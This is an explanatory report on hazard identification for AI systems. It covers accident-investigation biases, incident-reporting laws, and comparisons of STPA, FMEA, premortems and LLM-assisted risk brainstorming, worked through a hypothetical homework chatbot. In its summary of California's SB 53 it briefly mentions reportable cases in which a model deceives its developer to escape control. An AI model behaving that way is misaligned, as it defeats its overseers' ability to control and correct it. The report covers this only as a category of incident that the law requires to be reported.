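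Organisational obstacles may be a larger part of the problem than biased thinking. In *What you find is not always what you fix*, 22 Swedish investigators described what kept them from the ideal of finding the causes and then fixing them. Most of the obstacles resembled the organisational problems that contribute to accidents. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", for which a practical remedy was already available. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but a cause without a ready remedy may never enter the record for the next investigator to find.

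*The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 Swedish investigators, found that they underused data from risk analyses and audits. An investigator who never opens the original hazard list cannot notice that the hazard behind the accident was missing from it, and so will not ask why the first scoping left it out.

Even a major accident may leave the underlying assumptions intact. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011), in *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety*, observe that people can explain an accident in hindsight so that it fits their existing ideas. Almost any accident can be blamed on operator error, or on misuse if the system is a chatbot. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (2008) reports that organisations update their investigation methods only when they can no longer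 ignore the methods' failure to explain new kinds of accident. The methods typically lag 20 years or more behind the technology, according to the study, so the homework chatbot would be out of date long before they caught up with it.

### Where an unexpected AI harm gets recorded

People can investigate an unexpected harm only if someone has recorded it in a form that others can find. A company can keep every complaint and still miss the harm. Suppose the homework company's three categories normally receive about 500, 300 and 200 complaints a month, and 25 new reports of distress are split 12, 8 and 5 among them. Monthly totals of that size vary by about 22, 17 and 14 by chance, so nobody would notice the increases. If distress had its own category, which usually received five reports a month, a jump to 25 would be obvious.

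The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, is fairly well suited to recording unexpected kinds of incident. It defines an incident as an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated, without requiring any particular cause. It also keeps the original reports and allows several classification schemes for the same incident, so later researchers can reclassify old cases. But whether an incident is included depends heavily on journalists and other people noticing that an AI system was involved, which is much easier for a car crash than for a person who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot.

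Laws that require reporting define incidents more narrowly, and their definitions differ. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a *serious incident* mainly by its outcome: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This is a good way to include unexpected causes, since a user's serious illness would count whether it came from a wrong fact or from emotional dependence. But the Act's general duty to report such incidents applies to providers of high-risk systems, as do its main risk-assessment duties. These providers must report once they find a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and they will not find a link through emotional dependence if they have given it a probability of zero.

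As signed in September 2025, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers four kinds of event: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. Emotional dependence on an AI system could injure thousands of people one at a time without fitting any of these categories.

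A narrow duty lets officials read every report and respond within days. A law that required companies to report every distressed user would make the urgent cases hard to find. A less urgent channel for harms that fit no category could reduce the drawback of a narrow duty, provided that it kept the full description and that somebody regularly read it. If an "other" box only added to a total, the reader would, like Barnard, have a number for "something else" without knowing what it predicts.

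### When evidence breaks through

On 24 February 1989, the forward cargo door of a United Airlines Boeing 747 opened after take-off from Honolulu, and nine passengers were lost at sea. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-122*, earlier cases led investigators to spend much of their early work looking for a mistake by ground staff. Investigators had attributed two door failures on DC-10 aircraft, one of which killed 346 people, to such mistakes. They had also blamed ground staff when a door partly opened on a Pan Am 747 in 1987.

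The NTSB adopted its first report in April 1990, while the door was still at the bottom of the Pacific. The report concluded that earlier damage to the lock had allowed the door to look locked when it was not fully latched. That autumn, a crewed submersible recovered the door in two pieces. The latches had turned towards the open position after the door was closed and locked, and had bent the locks out of the way. The ground staff had not caused the damage. In June 1991, a short circuit opened the cargo door of another United 747 at a New York airport, which confirmed that faulty wiring could do this. The NTSB's *Explosive Decompression* (1992) replaced the first report and attributed the first door's opening to a faulty switch or wiring. This finding also cast doubt on the older conclusion about the Pan Am flight.

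The recovered door was powerful evidence because its condition was very unlikely if, as the first explanation held, the door had never been fully latched, and likely if something had driven the latches open. Another witness statement about the ground staff would have been compatible with both explanations. Recovering the door took a naval search and several dives, and many investigations cannot afford a comparable effort. The NTSB also had less reason than Boeing or United to defend the first explanation, and it was willing to replace its own published report.

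The same features appear in other corrections. After a hospital physicist showed AECL's engineers how to reproduce the Therac-25 fault, the company gave up its claim that the machine could not overdose a patient. The two defence contractors' hazard lists converged after months of further work on real designs. But in the forecasting tournament on existential risk, experts and superforecasters were no closer to agreement after months of argument, and no observation available at the time could have shown which group was right.

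A safety measure can protect people even when the diagnosis behind it is wrong. After the Pan Am incident, investigators probably identified the wrong cause, but the FAA still ordered airlines to reinforce the locks with steel so that neither a person nor a motor could force the latches open. United had scheduled that work on the Honolulu aircraft for April 1989, but the accident happened two months earlier.

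## Methods for finding what the first scope left out

Most safeguards protect only against hazards that someone has listed, though some, such as a reinforced lock on a cargo door, can also work against causes nobody listed. Engineers, psychologists and AI researchers have developed several methods for extending the list. Researchers who study these methods usually count the new entries and sometimes ask experts to rate them, but they rarely follow up to see which hazards turn out to be real.

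### STPA against older methods

FMEA starts from broken parts and HAZOP from deviations from a design. STPA looks for failures of control, which can occur while every part works as its designers intended. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, describe its four steps:

1. The analysts list the *losses* they want to prevent, such as injury to a worker, and the states of the system that could lead to them. They also set the system boundary.
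2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller gets.
3. For each control action, they ask when it would be dangerous to take it, to omit it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about, for example because a controller gets no feedback.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees. The 21 students who took part had little experience of safety analysis and worked in three groups of seven. Each group applied each method to a different system: a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. The students had to find *software safety requirements*, the rules that software must follow to prevent harm.

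| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about a third more requirements than FMEA in about a quarter more time. The groups had two hours for each task, so STPA users may have run out of time. But the shares of requirements add up to 100%, even though groups that analysed the same train doors must have found some of the same requirements. The total therefore probably counts those requirements more than once. If so, the experiment compared how long the lists were, not how complete. It also included only nine lists.

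Other comparisons found a smaller advantage or none. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a car's collision avoidance system and got similar results. Heikkilä's team compared STPA with HAZOP on driverless container carriers that share roads with trucks and pedestrians. The two methods took a similar amount of time and found mostly similar scenarios. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme found that STPA matched more of a benchmark analysis than three other methods did. However, a different analyst used each method, so STPA's better result may be due to its analyst's skill.

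The number of analysts may matter as much as the method. In *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, people who used another systems-based method did poorly on their own, but their combined lists agreed significantly better with an expert analysis.

These studies provide little evidence about hazards outside the scope. Heikkilä's STPA and HAZOP teams agreed on a definition of the system before they started, so the comparison was fair but could not test whether either method would correct a bad boundary. STPA gives more guidance on scope because analysts begin with what stakeholders value. But its handbook also suggests drawing the boundary around the parts that designers control, which for the homework chatbot could leave out the child using it at home.

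### Safety engineering for machine learning

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image systems, analyzing three scopes separately with each method.

| Scope | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist's use of the finished tool | 11 | 9 |

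Each method produced 47 entries, but the researchers did not try to make the lists complete, so the content of the entries is more informative than their number. With both methods, they found that a filter for non-English text might delete new English words, or words that only certain social groups use, and so make the tool less useful to artists from those groups. Only STPA led them to examine how teams work together. For example, the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements might send those requirements to the product team too late. These results fit the view in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) that the two methods complement each other.

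Each of the six analyses covered one scope and took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, for a total of 60 to 72. Rismani and colleagues treated a hazard as new if they knew of no earlier discussion of it. They acknowledge that predictions of failures that have not happened are hard to validate, and that a different scope can produce drastically different results.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024), a follow-up by Rismani and co-workers, adapts STPA to AI in a guideline called PHASE. Analysts who use it consider social losses, such as loss of privacy or creativity, alongside injuries. They also ask what could go wrong after retraining, an update or an expansion of use, and whether the system's role changes from one setting to another. For example, an alarm for infections in premature babies is only advice if doctors can ignore it, but it partly controls them if the hospital requires them to use it.

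Analysts who follow the guideline write down the losses first, so a reviewer can see which ones are missing and object. The guideline still cannot make analysts think of every harm. The three case studies did not compare PHASE with another method, so they do not show how much it adds.

### Premortems and "consider the opposite"

In a *premortem*, the leader asks the team to imagine that the project has already failed badly. Everyone silently writes down possible reasons, and then the team reads them out and looks for ways to prevent them. The exercise can take less than an hour. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in a 2007 article, where he wrote that imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it.

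That figure goes back to experiments that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989, but their results don't support a claim that strong. People who explained an event that was certain gave longer explanations, with more concrete reasons, than people who explained one that was only possible. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. The experiments did not test whether the reasons were correct.

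Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested premortems with 178 people who evaluated a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Premortems lowered confidence in the plan more than ordinary critiques or lists of pros and cons did. That is useful for an overconfident team, but lower confidence does not prove that people found more of the plan's real flaws.

People who *consider the opposite* look for reasons why their current judgment could be wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty mixed evidence about whether it deters crime. Participants still favoured the evidence for their own side when told to be fair, but less so when told to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the opposite.

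The technique also reduces anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked 60 German car experts to value a used car after mentioning a high or a low price. When the experts first had to give reasons why the suggested price was wrong, the gap between the high-price and low-price groups shrank by about two-thirds. It is less clear that the technique helps reviewers add hazards to a list. A reviewer who asks why the chatbot's 12 units might be too low could think of children, or could just raise the figure for leaked card details.

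### Asking the people affected

Before their analysis, Rismani and colleagues held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate image models. Both groups cared about efficiency, diversity and reputation, but only the artists emphasised creativity and access to artistic tools. Creativity and access became two of the six losses on which the researchers based every STPA analysis. The evidence is thin because the organisers had also presented an existing list of harms to the artists, which may have influenced what they said.

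The choice of participants can repeat the original omission. The organisers invited only artists who had used image models in their work, so an artist who refused to use them because a company had trained them on her pictures would not have qualified. If the homework company invited only its subscribers, it might hear from parents but would not hear from any of the children.

Participation is also slow and expensive. Participants know their own lives but often don't know how the system works, so someone has to explain it to them without suggesting the answers.

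### Working through a taxonomy

A *taxonomy* is an organised list of categories, and consulting one takes much less effort than consulting a group of people. Ziosi and colleagues report that the number of taxonomies of AI harms is growing, and that some are specific to chatbots or mental health. Most taxonomies of AI harms sort harms that are already known.

In their adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear power and aerospace, Wisakanto and colleagues instead start from *aspects* of the AI system, such as what it can do, what it knows, and what its tools and surroundings allow it to do. Assessors ask how each aspect could lead to harm, tracing paths forward from an ability to its effects on society and backward from a harm to its causes. For each path they record evidence, assumptions and a band of likelihood and severity, and a workbook combines the results into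 a report card.

For the homework chatbot, "knows about nutrition" would be listed under knowledge. An assessor starting from that entry might ask who would want dieting advice, even though the product is for homework. The benefit depends on how well the taxonomy covers the system. A trial comparing teams with and without the workbook would show how much it adds.

### Language models that propose harms

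Farsight (Wang et al., 2024) uses a language model to draw a branching diagram of possible uses, affected people and harms for people who write prompts for AI products. In a study with 42 users, participants became better at identifying harms on their own after using it. AHA! (Buçinca et al., 2023) combines typical AI errors with different groups of people in short scenarios, and crowd workers and a language model then describe the harm that could follow. They produced 4,113 descriptions for five uses of AI, and the combined set was more varied than the crowd's or the model's alone.

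Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested whether AI assistance improves a team's discussion. They ran ten workshops with 54 participants, and teams used a language model in five of the workshops. The teams discussed either a companion chatbot or a system for allocating donor kidneys. For the companion chatbot, AI-assisted teams listed 48% more items, but most of the extra items were not risks.

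| Items listed for the companion chatbot | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 |
| Ways to reduce risks | 78 | 54 |

The number of risks rose by only 20%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few teams. For the kidney system, AI-assisted teams listed 46 risks and the others 42. Five raters, recruited online from people who work in law or AI engineering, rated the AI-assisted teams' risks for the companion chatbot as more plausible and more severe, but not more novel. Govers and colleagues noticed that people's own ideas were more often about society and the long term, while the AI mostly suggested problems with the model's capabilities.

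#### A network of simulated stakeholders

In September 2026, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, proposed a way to get less obvious suggestions:

1. A language model plays a few typical stakeholders, such as a developer, a user and a regulator, and names other people whom the system affects. It then plays those people and names still more.
2. The program links these simulated stakeholders in a network of close-knit groups with a few connections between them. Each suggests risks after reading suggestions from some of its neighbours.
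3. The program ranks the risks by who suggested them. One version favours stakeholders who connect otherwise separate groups.

A simulated parent suggested that users of a companion chatbot might come to rely on it too much. The homework team had overlooked the same hazard in its complaints. The parent's suggestion got the highest possible score for novelty, although Zhou and colleagues note that earlier research had described the harm.

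The version that favoured connecting stakeholders scored an average of 3.48 out of 5 for novelty, about 1.1 points more than a single language model. But the researchers scored only suggestions that matched one of 244 risks, which 45 AI practitioners had listed in workshops and five experts had rated. Suggestions that no practitioner had made got no score, even though they are the main reason to use the tool. For 136 of the practitioners' risks, or 56%, none of the tools made a matching suggestion.

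In a second test, 40 young chatbot users from mostly non-Western backgrounds worked in 11 teams. Five teams started from a list of the practitioners' risks, and six from an equally long list of the simulated stakeholders' risks. Every team then traced the consequences of a companion chatbot in three rounds. Teams that started from the simulated stakeholders' list named 21.1 risks on average, and the others named 15.6. Both groups averaged 5.2 in the first round, so the difference came from the later rounds. The researchers counted the risks and sorted them by type, but did not measure their quality.

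Neither Zhou's nor Govers's team followed a product after release to see which predicted harms occurred. A company could do this cheaply by saving each method's list of predicted harms before release and comparing it with incident reports two years later, although the reports would not include hazards the company had prevented.

### Do the suggestions become a new anchor?

The list a team starts from probably shapes, to some extent, which risks it names. In Zhou's second test, teams that started from the simulated stakeholders' list named an average of 3.5 risks about safety failures and limits of the AI system, while teams that started from the practitioners' list named none. For privacy and security risks, the averages were 1.0 and 1.5, respectively. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the practitioners' list had anchored teams on familiar risks. But the simulated stakeholders' list may have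 anchored teams just as strongly on different risks. The experiment cannot settle this because no team worked without a list.

Some participants in Govers's workshops had the same worry. One said of the AI tool that "it can influence us, maybe we would come with different ideas". Another noticed that people became less critical of its suggestions when time was short. Many preferred to think of their own ideas first and use the tool when they got stuck. This is a good rule for a safety team too, because if every member writes a private list before anyone opens the tool, the team keeps its own ideas and can count what the model added.

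Widespread use of one model could also lead two teams to omit the same hazards, and a capture-recapture estimate based on their lists would then be too low.

### Staged release and scheduled re-scoping

A company can also accept that its first list is incomplete and limit the damage while it learns. In a *staged release*, it starts with a small number of users and adds more only if the results are good. Suppose a hazard causes harm on a fraction q of accounts during one stage, and the company hears about a fraction d of those cases. If cases are independent, the chance that it hears about at least one among n accounts is

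1 − (1 − q × d)ⁿ

If the homework chatbot harms a child on one account in 2,000 and parents report every case, a stage with 5,000 accounts gives the company a 92% chance of hearing about at least one. If parents report one case in ten, the chance falls to 22%. If the company invites only evening students who live alone, the chance is zero however many it invites. Staged release is also unsuitable for harms so severe that even one case is too many, and for harms that take longer to develop than the stage lasts.

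Scheduled re-scoping means going back to the first questions, about uses and affected people, instead of just updating the old scores. Rismani and colleagues want analysts to revise FMEA and STPA documents after significant changes to the system, new research findings, unexpected failures and near misses. PHASE adds changes in how people use the system. The homework company could turn these into specific triggers:

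| Trigger | What the homework company would watch for |
|---|---|
| The system changes | Retraining, a new search tool or a longer memory |
| The users or uses change | Childlike spelling, or many questions unrelated to homework |
| Something unexpected happens | A serious complaint or near miss that fits no category |
| The explanations fit badly | More reports of distress than a limit set in advance |
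| Outside knowledge changes | New research or a lawsuit about a similar chatbot |
| A fixed date arrives | Six months since the last review |

The fixed date is a backstop in case nobody notices the other triggers. If new hazards appear at random times, a review every six months will come, on average, three months after a hazard appears. Someone who did not write the first scope should decide whether a trigger has occurred. At OpenAI, the on-call staff saw the alert in June 2026 and decided the test could continue.

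### The case against longer lists

Most of these methods lengthen the list of hazards, which has drawbacks. Support theory predicts that splitting one hazard into five will raise the estimated risk even if nobody has learned anything new. A longer list also leaves a team less time for each hazard, as with the risk categories for frontier models. Long lists can also easily become paperwork, and paperwork did not protect the Nimrod aircraft.

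The workshops provide some evidence against the first worry. Participants with AI help listed more risks than the others, but after discussing the companion chatbot they rated their anxiety lower, at 1.77 out of 5 compared with 2.47. They were also more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend. But they had listed more than twice as many benefits, which may be why they felt calmer. A long list may therefore make a team too confident, which is at least as dangerous as making it too worried.

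A team can list a hazard without studying it in depth, which is the best reply to the point about attention. FMEA ranks its entries by a *risk priority number*, the product of scores from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Ranking by this number alone can place a severe hazard below a milder one. Harm to a child from dieting advice might score 9 × 2 × 5 = 90, below wrong explanations at 3 × 9 × 4 = 108. The team could avoid neglecting severe hazards by examining every one with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product. STPA also narrows the work, because analysts look only for problems that could cause one of the listed losses. Heikkilä and colleagues point out that a HAZOP, by contrast, records even deviations with no significant consequences.

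It is harder to keep a method from becoming mere paperwork, because managers can ignore its results. A company can at least record what each new entry led to, such as a test, a design change or a reasoned decision to do nothing. If a year's new entries have led to none of these, the company should change the method or stop using it.

### A premortem and STPA for the homework chatbot

Suppose the chatbot team holds a premortem before it settles the scope. The leader asks everyone to imagine that the chatbot has seriously harmed someone who never opened an account, and to write down who it was and what happened. She is this specific because most people would write about poor sales and software bugs if she said only that the product had failed. An engineer whose daughter borrows his tablet writes about a child who asked how to lose weight. A colleague writes about a pupil whose teacher wrongly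 accused him of submitting the chatbot's work as his own.

In the premortem, the team adds people to the list within an hour, but only people someone in the room can imagine. If nobody on the team had children or had taught in a school, the leader would need to invite a parent or teacher.

STPA would take longer, perhaps 10 to 12 hours if the work resembled one of Rismani's analyses. The team would begin with the loss "serious injury or illness of anyone who reads an answer", then draw the controls on the chatbot and examine them one by one.

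| Control action | When it is unsafe | How that could happen |
|---|---|---|
| The sign-up page grants access | Someone other than the subscriber is typing | The company checks age once and gets no later information about the user |
| The filter lets an answer through | The advice is safe for an adult but not for this reader | The filter treats every reader as an adult |
| The chatbot continues a conversation | A distressed user has been talking to it for hours | Nothing measures the total time |

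The team can fill in the first row without thinking of a child. In doing so, it discovers that it doesn't know who is typing, which is also a problem if the user is a confused grandparent or a flatmate. The team can also see where to put a safeguard, such as having the chatbot ask who is using it at the start of each session. But the result depends on how the team worded the loss. If it had written "serious injury or illness of a subscriber", it could have completed all four steps correctly and still missed the child.
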